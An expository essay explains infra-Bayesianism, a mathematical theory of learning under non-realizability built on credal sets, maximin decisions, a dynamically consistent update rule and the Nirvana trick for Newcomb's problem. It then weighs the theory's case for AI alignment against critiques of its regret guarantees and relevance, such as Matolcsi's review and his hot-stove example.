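# The value of infra-Bayesianism as alignment theory and the difficulty of learning it

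## What infra-Bayesianism is and how it works

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of learning and decision for agents whose hypotheses cannot include the true world. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, who posts as Diffractor, set it out in August 2020 on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical work on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend). *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020) credits Kosoy with almost all of the ideas and theorems, and Appel with writing them up and filling in the proofs. The theory belongs to Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, a programme to base alignment methods on a mathematical theory of agents with provable guarantees. Kosoy and Appel combined imprecise probability, an older branch of decision theory that economists also use, with reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn to act from rewards.

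### Bayesian learning and the missing truth

A Bayesian learner begins with a prior, a list of hypotheses with a probability attached to each. Every hypothesis is a complete probabilistic description of the environment. After each observation, the learner multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the probability that hypothesis gave the observation, then rescales the results to sum to one. Hypotheses that predicted the observation poorly lose probability to those that predicted it well.

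This works well if the true environment is on the list. Brittany Gelb (2025) explains in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* that any prior probability above zero is enough. The prior then has a "grain of truth", and a theorem of Blackwell and Dubins shows that the learner's predictions will eventually match what happens, as long as the learner keeps the same policy (a rule that fixes what to do after every possible history).

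Non-realizability means that the truth is not on the list, so the theorem doesn't apply. Gelb gives the example of a learner who watches coin flips and assumes the coin has a fixed but unknown bias, with all biases equally likely. The learner's probability for heads then follows Laplace's rule, which is the number of heads plus one, divided by the number of flips plus two. If the flips alternate between heads and tails, the forecast settles at 1/2, which misses the pattern but is a reasonable approximation. If they instead come in runs of doubling length (one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on), the forecast swings back and forth forever. After every run of heads, the rule gives heads a probability of exactly 2/3, just before a run of tails twice as long.

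Some guarantees still hold if the environment is ergodic, which roughly means that its statistical patterns eventually stop changing. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast about AI safety research, Kosoy said this assumption was far too strong, since the physical world reaches such a state only at its heat death.

Kosoy argues that adding more hypotheses would not solve the problem. An agent has to compute with its hypotheses, so each must take less computation than the agent as a whole. The real world contains the agent, along with other agents that may be more complex still, so no hypothesis the agent can use describes the world exactly. Self-prediction also leads to a paradox, because an agent that received a forecast of its own next action could do the opposite. Bayesian agents assign probability one to a false claim, which Kosoy described to AXRP as "a dogmatic belief that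 the world has low computational complexity".

A reader of Gelb's post objected that a learner need not be able to compute a hypothesis to learn whether it is true. For example, an unknown function might label each graph with either the size of the largest group of points that all connect to one another or the size of the largest group with no connections between them. Both quantities are intractable to compute on large graphs, but the learner can find out which one the function uses by asking for the label of a single graph in which every point connects to every other. One reply under the post was that the example is valid but such cases are contrived, and that nobody is likely to find a class of hypotheses that people can write down in practice, that an agent can feasibly learn, and that contains an exact description of the universe. This is convincing for the physical world, though the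 obstacle it describes is a practical one rather than a theorem about every possible learner.

### Sets of distributions and the worst case

An agent that cannot describe the whole world may still be able to describe part of it. Suppose the world is an infinite sequence of bits in which every even-numbered bit is 0 and the odd-numbered bits are arbitrary, perhaps not even computable. A Bayesian hypothesis has to assign probabilities to the odd bits, and 50-50 is still a definite claim. An agent that treats the odd bits as independent fair coin flips is certain that half of them will be ones in the long run, and will accept any bet on them at slightly better than 1:1 odds. The infra-Bayesian hypothesis makes no claim about the odd bits, because it is the set of all probability distributions under which the even bits are certain to be 0.

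The agent here has Knightian uncertainty about the odd bits, meaning that it assigns no probabilities to their values. The economist Frank Knight described this kind of uncertainty in 1921. The agent's beliefs form a credal set, which is a closed convex set of probability distributions used in place of a single distribution. "Convex" means that any mixture of two members is also a member, and "closed" means that the set includes its limit points. For a single yes-or-no event, a credal set is an interval of probabilities, such as 0.3 to 0.45.

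Without a single distribution, the agent has no single expected utility to maximise, so it needs another decision rule. Diffractor and Kosoy chose maximin. The agent finds the lowest expected utility that any distribution in the set gives each policy, then chooses the policy for which this value is highest. They call the imagined adversary who picks the worst case Murphy, which is only a name for the minimum in the formula. Murphy picks a distribution, not an outcome, so a coin that is fair in every distribution in the set stays fair. In the bit example, the agent values a bet on an even bit at its usual expected value and counts a bet on an odd bit as lost.

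In return, the agent gets a lower bound on its expected utility. Kosoy explained on AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) that if the true environment is anywhere in the convex set, the agent is guaranteed at least the expected utility it computed. Averaging over the set would lose this guarantee, because the average is just another precise distribution, and the expected utility under it is not a lower bound for the other members of the set.

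Gelb gives an example in which the difference costs money. Two yes-no questions each have an even chance of either answer, and Omega, a powerful predictor, chooses which one to ask. The respondent may decline to bet; otherwise a right answer wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. Bob, a Bayesian, assumes that his answers have no influence on the truth, so the bet looks favourable and he takes it. But he will be right about both questions only a quarter of the time. In the other three quarters, Omega can pick a question he will get wrong, so he loses 47.5 cents a round on average. Ingrid, who is infra-Bayesian, holds a credal set that covers every way Omega might choose. Whatever answers she plans, betting loses on average under some member of the set, while declining is worth zero under all of them, so she declines. Bob could also avoid the loss, but only by adopting an odd causal theory in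 which his answers affect the facts.

Worst-case reasoning about everything at once would paralyse an agent. Infra-Bayesianism confines it to one of two levels. The agent has many hypotheses (the even bits are all 0; they are all 1; they spell out the binary digits of pi) and holds an ordinary prior over them, with ordinary probabilities. Murphy operates only inside each hypothesis. The value of a policy is therefore

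p₁ × (worst expected utility under hypothesis 1) + p₂ × (worst expected utility under hypothesis 2) + …

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the prior probabilities. If the even bits do spell out pi, the agent can learn this and exploit it, much as a Bayesian would, and it never has to form a view about the odd ones.

This arrangement also keeps the most pessimistic hypotheses from affecting the agent's choices. Suppose an agent assigns 95% probability to a hypothesis in which a gambling game works normally and 5% to one in which anything can happen, including a meteor strike that kills the player. Under the second hypothesis, Murphy sends the meteor whatever the agent does, so the hypothesis adds the same amount to the value of every policy and doesn't change which policy is best. An agent that had Knightian uncertainty about the meteor and assigned no probabilities would behave differently, and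 might focus on whatever still has value if the meteor falls.

### Updating

Credal sets do not by themselves have a satisfactory update rule. The obvious method is to condition every distribution in the set on what the agent has seen and then apply maximin again. Diffractor and Kosoy show why this fails with a small example. A fair coin lands, the agent sees it, and the agent says "heads" or "tails". In an environment called COPY, the reward is 1 if the word matches the coin and 0 if it does not. In REVERSE HEADS, a coin that lands tails brings 0.5 whatever the agent says; if it lands heads, "tails" earns 1 and "heads" earns 0. The agent has Knightian uncertainty between the two environments. Before the flip, its four possible plans have these expected rewards:

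| Plan | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Match the coin | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always say "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Say the opposite of the coin | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

Under maximin, the agent chooses the policy "always say tails". Suppose the coin then lands heads. This had probability one half in both environments, so after a naive update the agent is still uncertain which one it is in. Saying "heads" earns 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" earns 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS, so both answers have a worst case of 0. The agent is now indifferent between them, even though its original plan specified "tails".

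The calculation left out the value from the branch in which the coin landed tails. The agent would have said "tails" there, which contributes 0.5 to its expected reward in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. If we add these amounts back and weight the heads branch by its probability of one half, "heads" is worth 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 in COPY and 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, so it guarantees 0.25. "Tails" is worth 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS, so it guarantees 0.5, and the agent still says "tails" as planned.

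The agent also has to remember how well each distribution predicted the observation. If one gave it a probability of 0.5 and another 0.01, conditioning each separately erases that fifty-fold difference. Scaling the distributions by 0.5 and 0.01 preserves it, but under maximin, scaling alone would make Murphy favour the distribution that the evidence counts against. With utilities between 0 and 1, the distribution scaled by 0.01 would have an expected utility of at most 0.01, so it would nearly always be the minimum. The stored value corrects for this, because most of that distribution's expected utility came from branches that did not occur.

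Each member of the set therefore needs a scale and a stored value as well as a distribution. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, who programmed a first small implementation, give the definitions in a compact form. An a-measure (short for "affine measure") is a pair

(λμ, b)

in which μ is a probability distribution over histories, λ ≥ 0 is the scale, and b ≥ 0 records value from branches already ruled out. If f assigns a return to each history, the a-measure gives it the value

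λE[f] + b

where E[f] is the expected value of f under μ. An infradistribution is a set of a-measures, judged by its worst member: the value of f is the lowest λE[f] + b in the set. A credal set is the special case in which every λ is 1 and every b is 0.

To update on an observation, let L equal 1 on the histories that agree with it and 0 on all others, and let g be the return that the agent's plan brings. Each a-measure changes as follows:

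(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λE[(1 − L)g])

The distribution keeps only the surviving histories, and the expected return from the eliminated ones moves into b. The agent then shifts and rescales the set so that a constant return of 0 has value 0 and a constant return of 1 has value 1. In the coin example, COPY keeps half its probability and gets b = 0.5, while REVERSE HEADS keeps half and gets b = 0.25. Rescaling subtracts 0.25 from each b and divides everything by 0.5. "Tails" then has value 0.5 and "heads" has value 0, the same order as before. If the set contains only one a-measure, rescaling removes b and the update reduces to Bayes' rule.

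The rule ensures dynamic consistency, which means that after an observation, the agent still wants to do what it had planned to do in that case. Like Bayes' rule, it has the agent defer to its earlier self. Learning guarantees are defined from the standpoint of the prior, so an algorithm built to meet them has reason to stay faithful to the prior. Unusually, because g appears in the formula, the update also depends on the agent's utility function and on what it would have done in branches that never happened, as Kosoy pointed out on AXRP. Two infra-Bayesian agents with the same initial beliefs and the same evidence can therefore end up with different beliefs if their utility functions differ.

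Kosoy prefers to describe the same objects as ways of assigning expected values to bets. A probability distribution does this linearly, so the value of an average of two bets is the average of their values. An infradistribution need only be monotone (a bet that pays more everywhere is worth at least as much) and concave (an average of two bets is worth at least the average of their values). For example, a bet that pays 1 if a particular odd bit is 1 is worth nothing in the worst case, and so is a bet that pays 1 if that bit is 0. Half of each pays 0.5 for certain, so the average is worth more than either bet alone.

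### Newcomb's problem and the Nirvana trick

An agent's environment can include other agents that predict what it will do. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor offers the agent two boxes. The transparent box contains 1 unit of money. The opaque box contains 10 if the predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expects the agent to take both. The contents are fixed before the agent chooses, so taking both boxes always yields 1 more than taking only the opaque one. Yet if the predictor is reliable, agents who take only the opaque box get 10, while agents who take both get 1.

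Reinforcement learning has no direct way to state that the predictor foresees the agent's policy, because its environments respond only to actions. Diffractor and Kosoy work around this by letting Murphy choose the prediction. The hypothesis contains one environment in which the predictor expects one box and another in which it expects two. They then add a fictional rule, which they call the Nirvana trick, that sends the agent to a state of unlimited reward if its action contradicts the prediction.

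| Choice | One box predicted | Two boxes predicted | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box, without the trick | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Two boxes, without the trick | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| One box, with the trick | 10 | unlimited | 10 |
| Two boxes, with the trick | unlimited | 1 | 1 |

Without the trick, a maximin agent takes both boxes. With it, a wrong prediction can never be the worst case, so Murphy always predicts correctly, and taking one box earns ten times as much as taking both. The promise of unlimited reward doesn't conflict with anything the agent observes, because a perfect predictor never errs and the reward never arrives. The agent must use deterministic policies, however. A policy that chose at random between taking one box and taking both would contradict either prediction some of the time, and any chance of an unlimited reward has unlimited expected value.

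Kosoy told AXRP that the idea began as an ad hoc device. A more natural interpretation was found later. If a hypothesis assigns the empty set of distributions to an event, that event is impossible. The minimum over an empty set is infinite by convention, so the reward is unlimited. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, a later post in the series that begins with Gelb's essay, uses distributions that may sum to less than one and interprets the missing probability as the probability of a logical contradiction.

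The trick fails in a variant of the problem where both boxes are transparent and the predictor fills the large one only if it expects the agent to leave the small one behind on seeing the large one full. Murphy can have the predictor expect the agent to take both boxes, and so leave the large box empty. The agent then never sees a full box, so nothing tests the prediction, and Murphy doesn't risk giving the agent the unlimited reward. This variant violates a condition that Kosoy and Appel call pseudocausality, which requires that what happens not depend on what the agent would do in a situation that has probability zero. A little noise restores the solution. If the large box is sometimes full regardless of the prediction, a wrong prediction might be exposed, so Murphy has to avoid it. An agent can supply this noise by occasionally acting at random, as learning algorithms often do anyway to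 explore. Kosoy thought this workable but "a little hacky".

### Laws, regret and traps

The examples so far have treated a hypothesis as a set of environments, but this includes detail that makes no difference. Suppose a set contains one environment that always produces outcome 0 and another that always produces outcome 1. Adding a third, which produces 0 after one action and 1 after the other, changes nothing the agent can detect, because whatever the agent does, the third environment behaves exactly like one of the first two. The theory therefore defines a hypothesis as a law (the 2020 posts call it a belief function), which assigns to each policy the set of distributions over histories that the policy could produce. A law constrains some features of the environment and leaves the rest to Murphy.

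A policy's regret under a law is the best worst-case value that any policy achieves under that law, minus the policy's own worst-case value. An agent that does not yet know which law holds will usually have some regret, because finding out takes time. The formal treatment multiplies a reward t steps in the future by γ^t, where γ is just below 1, and scales the total to lie between 0 and 1. As γ approaches 1, the agent's horizon lengthens and rewards lost to early exploration matter less. A set of laws is a learnable class if a single rule for choosing a policy at each γ brings regret to zero, in this limit, under every law in the set. If the true environment satisfies any one of those laws, an agent that follows this rule with a long enough horizon will do at least about as well as that law guarantees, even if no hypothesis describes the environment exactly.

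Some classes are not learnable, usually because of a trap, an action with irreversible consequences. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (Matolcsi, 2023) gives the standard example. In one environment, a certain first move leads to Heaven, where losses are minimal forever, and any other first move leads to Hell, where they are maximal forever. In the other environment, the destinations are swapped. An agent that makes that first move with probability p has a regret of 1 − p in the first environment and p in the second, so its regret is at least 1/2 in one of them. A longer horizon does not help, because the agent can only learn which environment it is in after making the first move, which it cannot undo.

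Infra-Bayesianism does not solve this problem. An ordinary environment is a law that leaves Murphy no choice, so if no Bayesian learner can succeed in both of a pair of environments, no infra-Bayesian learner can either. Matolcsi regards the lack of a good account of traps as a serious limitation of both theories, because the real world is full of traps, death being the most obvious. But Matolcsi also considers this a separate problem from non-realizability, and one that infra-Bayesianism does not try to address. Learning theorists usually get their guarantees by assuming that the agent can recover from any mistake.

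## The case that it matters for AI alignment

### The argument from guarantees

Supporters of infra-Bayesianism start from the view that testing alone cannot show that a powerful AI system is safe. Kosoy (2023) argues in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that without an underlying theory, nobody can be confident that results from existing systems will carry over to new domains, larger scales and different architectures. With a theory, researchers could model an AI design mathematically and prove that it is aligned within the model, or at least form a well-supported conjecture, as cryptographers do about their protocols. Such a proof would depend on its assumptions, just as a provably secure protocol does not protect a user whose password is their birthday. But engineers would have a definite list of assumptions to check, instead of a chain of plausible steps that might each contain a mistake.

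The proofs would mostly be about learning. A Bayesian agent does well on average over the worlds in its prior, but it may still do badly in the world it is actually in. Learning theorists therefore try to prove that an agent will approach the best possible behaviour in every environment of some class, and to calculate how fast. The speed matters for alignment because an AI that has to learn what people value must do so from a practical amount of information.

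Almost all guarantees of this kind in reinforcement learning assume realizability, meaning that one of the agent's hypotheses is exactly true. They therefore do not cover an agent that acts in the physical world. Supporters conclude that a theory of learning without realizability has to come first.

The gap is especially awkward for alignment because an AI has to learn about the people and other AI systems around it. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to a certain class. A strategy that does well against every member of the class may have to lie outside it, so if Bob learns to play well, he may end up with a strategy that Alice has ruled out. One proposed solution gives both players access to the same "reflective oracle", an idealised device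 that lets them reason about each other without an infinite regress, but this works only if someone has coordinated their designs in advance. Kosoy told AXRP that self-improvement raises a similar problem, because an agent that reasons about changing itself runs into the paradox of self-prediction.

Kosoy also makes a broader argument about any basic feature of intelligent agency that researchers do not understand. An AI without the feature is probably too weak to protect humanity from other, misaligned AIs. If an AI has the feature and nobody understands how, it is probably misaligned itself, because few possible AIs are aligned and designers who cannot explain part of how theirs works are likely to build one that is not. This argument would justify work on many questions about agents, so it does not show that non-realizability deserves priority. The narrower argument about guarantees supports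 infra-Bayesianism more strongly, but only for people who accept that alignment needs proofs of this kind.

### What the agenda would build on it

The learning-theoretic agenda starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI has a prior over all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones, and maximises its expected reward. No computer can run it, it has no guarantee of doing well in any particular environment, and its goals can refer only to its own observations. The agenda tries to fix these and other defects, and infra-Bayesianism is its main answer to non-realizability.

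There are alternatives to infra-Bayesianism. Some researchers have tried to show that a prior favouring simple hypotheses can predict the regular parts of a world that is too complex to predict as a whole. Others work on agnostic guarantees, which allow an agent's losses to grow with the distance between the true environment and the agent's best hypothesis. Kosoy argues that agnostic guarantees can be rewritten in infra-Bayesian form, and does not see how either alternative would reproduce infra-Bayesianism's treatment of Newcomb's problem. Kosoy and Pathak add that agnostic guarantees in reinforcement learning usually require an unmanageable amount of data.

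The most ambitious application so far is infra-Bayesian physicalism. AIXI's hypotheses are about the agent's own inputs and outputs, which is not how scientists describe the world. The equations of physics are simple, but equations for the colours that reach one person's retina would be extremely complicated. An agent that puts itself at the centre can also reach strange conclusions. For example, an influential AI might decide that it probably lives in a simulation, because simulators would have more reason to simulate an influential agent than an ordinary one. Its less influential user would not draw the same conclusion, so the AI might act on beliefs the user would reject. A physicalist agent instead has hypotheses about the whole universe and which computations it is running, including the agent's own program. Its values are also about which computations run, so they do not depend on any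 one agent's senses. Kosoy conjectures that two physicalist agents with similar priors and mostly shared evidence would come to similar beliefs. However, the framework places a strange restriction on values, called the monotonicity principle.

Kosoy would use physicalism in an alignment method called Physicalist Superimitation. For each hypothesis about the universe, the AI would pick out the computations that are agents and identify its user among them, perhaps as the agent in closest causal contact with it when it was first switched on. It would then infer what the user wants from the user's program and pursue those goals more effectively than the user could. It would consider only the user's past, before the AI had any influence, so that it had nothing to gain by changing what the user wants. The method is still an informal sketch, and Kosoy does not base the case for the agenda on it.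 In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy is fairly optimistic that the programme leads to a solution, but much less certain that it will arrive in time.

### Assessments by Appel and Shah

In a later review of the 2020 introduction, Appel still endorsed it and considered the theory a large and tractable line of research. His reason was that the mathematics kept getting simpler and more connected. For instance, the Nirvana trick, once a "weird hack that happens to work", now followed naturally from a more elegant formulation. Appel is a co-author of the theory, so his review mainly shows that knowing it well had not discouraged him.

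Rohin Shah, an outsider to the work, assessed it for the *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of alignment research. Shah presented infra-Bayesianism as an approach to embedded agency, the problem of how an agent can reason about a world it is part of. Shah called it significant progress on that problem, but did not yet feel any closer to understanding the problem philosophically.

In a correction to Shah's summary, Kosoy wrote that imprecise probability had already shown how to make decisions under Knightian uncertainty. Infra-Bayesianism's new contributions, according to Kosoy, were the link to reinforcement learning theory, with its regret bounds, and the application to problems such as Newcomb's. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* also notes that the infra-Bayesian update rule is equivalent to one the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had already described in other mathematical terms.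 The theory's value for alignment therefore depends mostly on what it can prove about learning.

### Why assume the worst?

Shah also questioned the choice of maximin, since nothing seemed to force an agent to assume the worst. The solution to Newcomb's problem works just as well if the agent assumes the best case and a wrong prediction brings unlimited punishment instead of unlimited reward. A wrong prediction can then never be the best case, so the agent again acts as if the predictor were always right and takes one box. Kosoy agreed that this would work. Shah did not think risk aversion could justify maximin either, because cautious people do not literally plan for the worst case. Shah suggested that many other decision rules might do equally well.

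Kosoy replied that maximin is meant to provide guarantees, since if a law is true, the agent can expect at least the law's worst-case value. The best-case value is only an upper bound, so an agent that maximised it would have no assurance of getting close to it.

Kosoy also cited an unpublished theorem, according to which virtually any guarantee a designer might want can take this form. Suppose a designer writes a list of increasingly strict requirements, each setting a minimum expected utility for every possible environment, and wants a policy that satisfies the strictest requirement possible. Under mild assumptions, there is a law for which the maximin policy does this. The well-known rule of minimising the largest possible regret also reduces to maximin if the hypotheses may depend on the agent's utility function.

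This answers the question about best-case reasoning well. It does not show that maximin is the only sensible rule, and readers cannot check the conditions of an unpublished theorem. In 1989, Gilboa and Schmeidler derived maximin over a set of distributions from axioms about rational preferences, which gives it some independent support. Kosoy has since conjectured that axioms also single out maximin within infra-Bayesianism, and wrote that a proof would do much to settle doubts about the rule.

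One reader of the 2020 introduction objected on more practical grounds that nobody chooses plans by how well they work out in the worst case, since a person might die of a stroke in the next few seconds. Kosoy answered that an infra-Bayesian agent would not do so either, because it has a prior over many laws. One of these laws can put an upper limit on the probability of a stroke, and the agent can learn that this law holds and plan accordingly. The agent assumes the worst only about things that are "not only unknown but unknowable". Planning for an average case instead would bring back the Bayesian agent's false belief that the world is computationally simple.

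A different reader worried that an agent might destroy resources to keep Murphy from using them. Appel worked through a case with two hypotheses. Under one, the world behaves normally and burning energy is a waste. Under the other, the more energy there is, the more harm can happen, so burning it helps. The agent acts normally as long as

p₁ × (utility lost by burning energy in the normal world) > p₂ × (worst-case utility gained by burning energy in the dangerous world)

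where p₁ and p₂ are the prior probabilities of the two hypotheses. With a sensible prior, the agent leaves the energy alone. But the prior does not remove pessimism altogether, and an agent that gave the dangerous hypothesis enough weight would burn the energy.

Shah raised a subtler case, in which another agent chooses the odd bits of a sequence and seems slightly more likely to choose 1 than 0. A cautious person might place a small bet on 1, while an agent with complete Knightian uncertainty about those bits would never bet. Appel replied that the agent would also have hypotheses under which the odd bits are partly predictable, so it would probably bet occasionally and stop if it kept losing. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) makes this point more generally. Several laws can be true of the same environment, and an agent with low regret under all of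 them will earn, on average, at least about as much as the most favourable true law guarantees. If the world is not hostile, the agent can benefit from that to the extent that one of its laws captures the favourable pattern.

Maximin also makes some learning problems solvable. Researchers who study adversarial environments often measure an agent's regret against the best fixed choice in hindsight. But in some environments with a hidden opponent, that regret must grow exponentially with episode length. Appel and Kosoy avoid this result by comparing the agent with the maximin value, which is easier to match.

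### Which laws can an agent learn?

These guarantees depend on learnable classes, and researchers have proved that two basic kinds of law form such classes. The simpler kind is the infra-bandit. In an ordinary bandit problem, an agent chooses one of several "arms" in each of T rounds and receives a reward, and its choices do not change what the arms offer later. In an infra-bandit, each arm has a credal set instead of a single distribution, and Murphy may pick a different distribution from the set each round.

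If the number of arms is finite, the proof uses older work on adversarial bandits, in which an opponent can set the rewards at will. Let V be the maximin value of the true law. Some arm has an expected reward of at least V in every round, whatever Murphy does, so an agent that always played it would expect to earn at least TV over T rounds. A standard algorithm called Exp3 falls short of the best fixed arm by an expected amount that grows only about as fast as √T, so it expects to earn at least TV minus that amount. The shortfall per round shrinks to zero as T grows. Exp3 does not take the law as an input, so the same bound holds for every law in the class.

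The other kind is based on POMDPs, or partially observable Markov decision processes. A POMDP has hidden states. The current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state, and the agent sees only an observation that depends on the state. In an infra-POMDP, the state and action determine a credal set, from which Murphy chooses the distribution of the next state. Infra-POMDP laws with finitely many states are learnable if they are communicating, meaning the agent can always get from any state to any other. This rules out traps, so the agent loses only the time it takes to recover from a mistake.

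Learnability means only that regret disappears in the limit, and later papers work out how quickly. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024), a master's thesis that became a journal article in 2025, considers bandits whose arms are points in a space, so that what the agent learns from one arm can carry over to others. For a large class of these problems, regret over T rounds grows in proportion to √T. If we ignore constant factors, the average loss per round is about 0.01 over 10,000 rounds and 0.001 over a million. Ordinary linear bandits, which have no Murphy, have the same growth rate in the worst case, so the weaker assumptions do not slow learning much. On the Alignment Forum, Kosoy wrote that the result increased confidence that infra-Bayesianism was a viable approach.

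Appel and Kosoy extended the theory from bandits to a much wider range of decisions, including reinforcement learning in separate episodes. They adapted the decision-estimation coefficient, a measure of how hard a learning problem is. A good choice should either earn close to the best available reward or help to tell the remaining hypotheses apart, and the coefficient measures how much reward the agent may have to give up when its choices reveal little. With credal sets, any environment that fits a narrow hypothesis also fits a broader one containing it, but not the other way round. Appel and Kosoy therefore replaced the usual distance between hypotheses with a one-way distance, which is small when one set lies almost inside the other. Their upper and lower bounds on regret do not match, but they are close enough to determine which classes of hypotheses allow regret to grow as T raised to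 a power less than 1.

For reinforcement learning with S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps each, Appel and Kosoy proved a regret bound of about H√(S³AT), ignoring logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound was about H²∛(SAT²), which is worse when T is large. But their algorithm is not computationally efficient, so the result puts an upper limit on how much experience an agent needs without giving it a practical way to learn.

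*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studies prediction alone, without rewards or probabilities. When a learner predicts the motion of a car, for example, the laws of physics limit where the car can go next, but the driver's choices remain open. The learner therefore predicts a set of possible outcomes. The prediction is correct if it contains what happens and includes nothing that the true hypothesis rules out, so a learner cannot succeed by predicting that anything might happen. Depending on the class of hypotheses, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of mistakes the best learner makes in the worst case over N predictions stays below a fixed limit, grows like √N, or grows in proportion to N. The √N case does not occur in classical online learning, where each hypothesis allows only one answer.

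In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak took up the question of computing time, which was still open. They studied bandits in which the arms and outcomes each fill a ball, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations relating the chosen arm to the average outcome. The equations fix some features of the outcome and leave the others to Murphy. For this class, they found an algorithm that has regret of about √T and runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

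A simpler version of the algorithm shows how the proof works. The agent plays in blocks of n rounds and uses a single arm throughout each block. It keeps track of a region of arm-outcome combinations that it considers possible, and chooses the arm whose worst outcome within this region is best. If a block's average outcome falls inside the region, the agent loses at most about √n in that block. If it falls outside, the block may cost as much as n, but the agent then enlarges the region, and it will need to do this only about log n times. With T/n blocks in all, total regret is at most about

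n log n + T/√n

and choosing n = T^(2/3) makes this roughly T^(2/3). The improved version ends a block as soon as the outcomes stray too far from the region, which brings regret down to about √T. Kosoy and Pathak did most of the work on the first bound themselves, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found the improvement from their notes.

Small changes to the problem make it NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it in general unless P equals NP. For example, if the outcomes fill a simplex (a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent) instead of a ball, even an agent that already knows the true law cannot efficiently find the best arm. Kosoy and Pathak also constructed a problem in which finding the best arm is easy once the law is known, but learning the law well enough to act on it is computationally hard. An agent in the real world would need laws much richer than linear equations,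 and the agenda still lacks a class of laws that is both rich enough to describe that world and easy enough to learn.

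## Doubts about its results and its relevance

David Matolcsi came to infra-Bayesianism from pure mathematics and studied it for three and a half months under Kosoy at SERI MATS, a mentoring programme for new alignment researchers. In February 2023, he published a mostly critical review. The original posts begin with large problems, followed by pages of formulas that Matolcsi had assumed solved most of them. He found many definitions and some conjectures, but hardly any desirable properties that had been proved for infra-Bayesian agents and not for AIXI. He thought this was respectable for a few years' work by about two people, but that it gave a newcomer little reason, apart from Kosoy's intuition, to expect more from this approach than from another.

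The regret bounds that Kosoy, Appel and Pathak have since proved answer part of this complaint. But an agent may have low regret under every law it considers and still face a world that those laws describe only in part. In the review's technical companion, *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, Matolcsi asked the harder question of what anyone can prove about the agent's behaviour in such a world. He concluded that the guarantees are weak, though better than the classical ones.

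### What a partial law can guarantee

In Matolcsi's main example, an agent loses nothing if it plays action X and 1 if it plays action Y. It also loses 10 whenever it observes a 1, and nothing when it observes a 0. Its actions don't affect the observations, so it should always play X. The observations follow a fixed pattern, with a 1 at every square-free position (a number not divisible by any square larger than 1) and a 0 everywhere else. The sequence begins 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1.

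A classical learner whose hypotheses are POMDPs with finitely many states can get this wrong forever. The pattern has a vanishingly small probability under every such hypothesis, so a policy that plays Y for as long as the pattern continues has almost no expected regret under any of them. It is therefore a good policy by the standards of classical theory, even though it makes a needless mistake on every turn in the actual environment.

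Now give an infra-Bayesian agent a law under which every position divisible by 4 or 9 holds a 0, while Murphy controls the rest. The square-free pattern obeys this law. Against the flawed policy, Murphy could put a 1 at every free position. These make up

1 − 1/4 − 1/9 + 1/36 ≈ 0.667

of the total, so the agent would lose about 6.67 per turn. The pattern would break at position 25, which is divisible by 5² but not by 4 or 9, and the agent would play X from then on. Or Murphy could produce the square-free sequence, in which a proportion 6/π² ≈ 0.608 of the positions hold a 1. The agent would then lose about 6.08 per turn from the observations and another 1 from playing Y, which makes 7.08. Murphy prefers this. An agent that always plays X never loses more than 6.67 per turn on average, so the flawed policy has a regret of about 0.41 per turn that never shrinks. No agent with low regret under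 this law can have the flaw, even though the law leaves two thirds of the sequence open.

However, the law has to be close enough to the truth. If the agent had only a law about multiples of 4, Murphy could put a 1 at 75% of positions, for a loss of 7.5 per turn, and would have no reason to follow the square-free pattern. Low regret under that law alone would again permit the flaw. In this example, a law protects the agent only if the good luck it leaves unexplained is worth less than the loss from the mistake.

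The companion also qualifies the original case against Bayesian learning. The standard example is a sequence whose even bits are all 0. In 2011, Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane proved that a normalised form of Solomonoff induction, the prediction method behind AIXI, eventually predicts those bits with near certainty, whatever the odd bits are. Matolcsi expected the same to hold if each even bit is 0 with 80% probability, but he knew of no proof. He defends infra-Bayesianism here by arguing that a theory of learning should make such an obvious pattern easy to learn, without requiring a difficult theorem.

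Some failures affect both Bayesian and infra-Bayesian agents. Matolcsi imagines observations that spell out a message in Morse code, promising 1,000 good observations if the agent plays Y until turn 1,000. The promise proves false, and a new message promises something similar for turn 10,000. An agent with a sufficiently odd prior keeps believing these messages for about the first 18% of its effective lifetime, even if it follows the best possible policy for that prior. An infra-Bayesian agent can fail in the same way. A prior that favours simple hypotheses might prevent this, but it might do so for Bayesian agents too.

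### The hot stove

Matolcsi's best-known objection is a story about an agent that has learned that a hot stove always burns its hand. When it rains and the agent stubs its toe, things are as bad as it expected. When the rain stops, the agent can explain the improvement as Murphy trying to lure it to the stove, so it stays away. Then it finds a coin. The sunshine and the coin together are worth more to the agent than an unburned hand, so they can't be part of a plan to hurt it. None of its laws accounts for such luck, so it no longer has a reason to avoid touching the stove.

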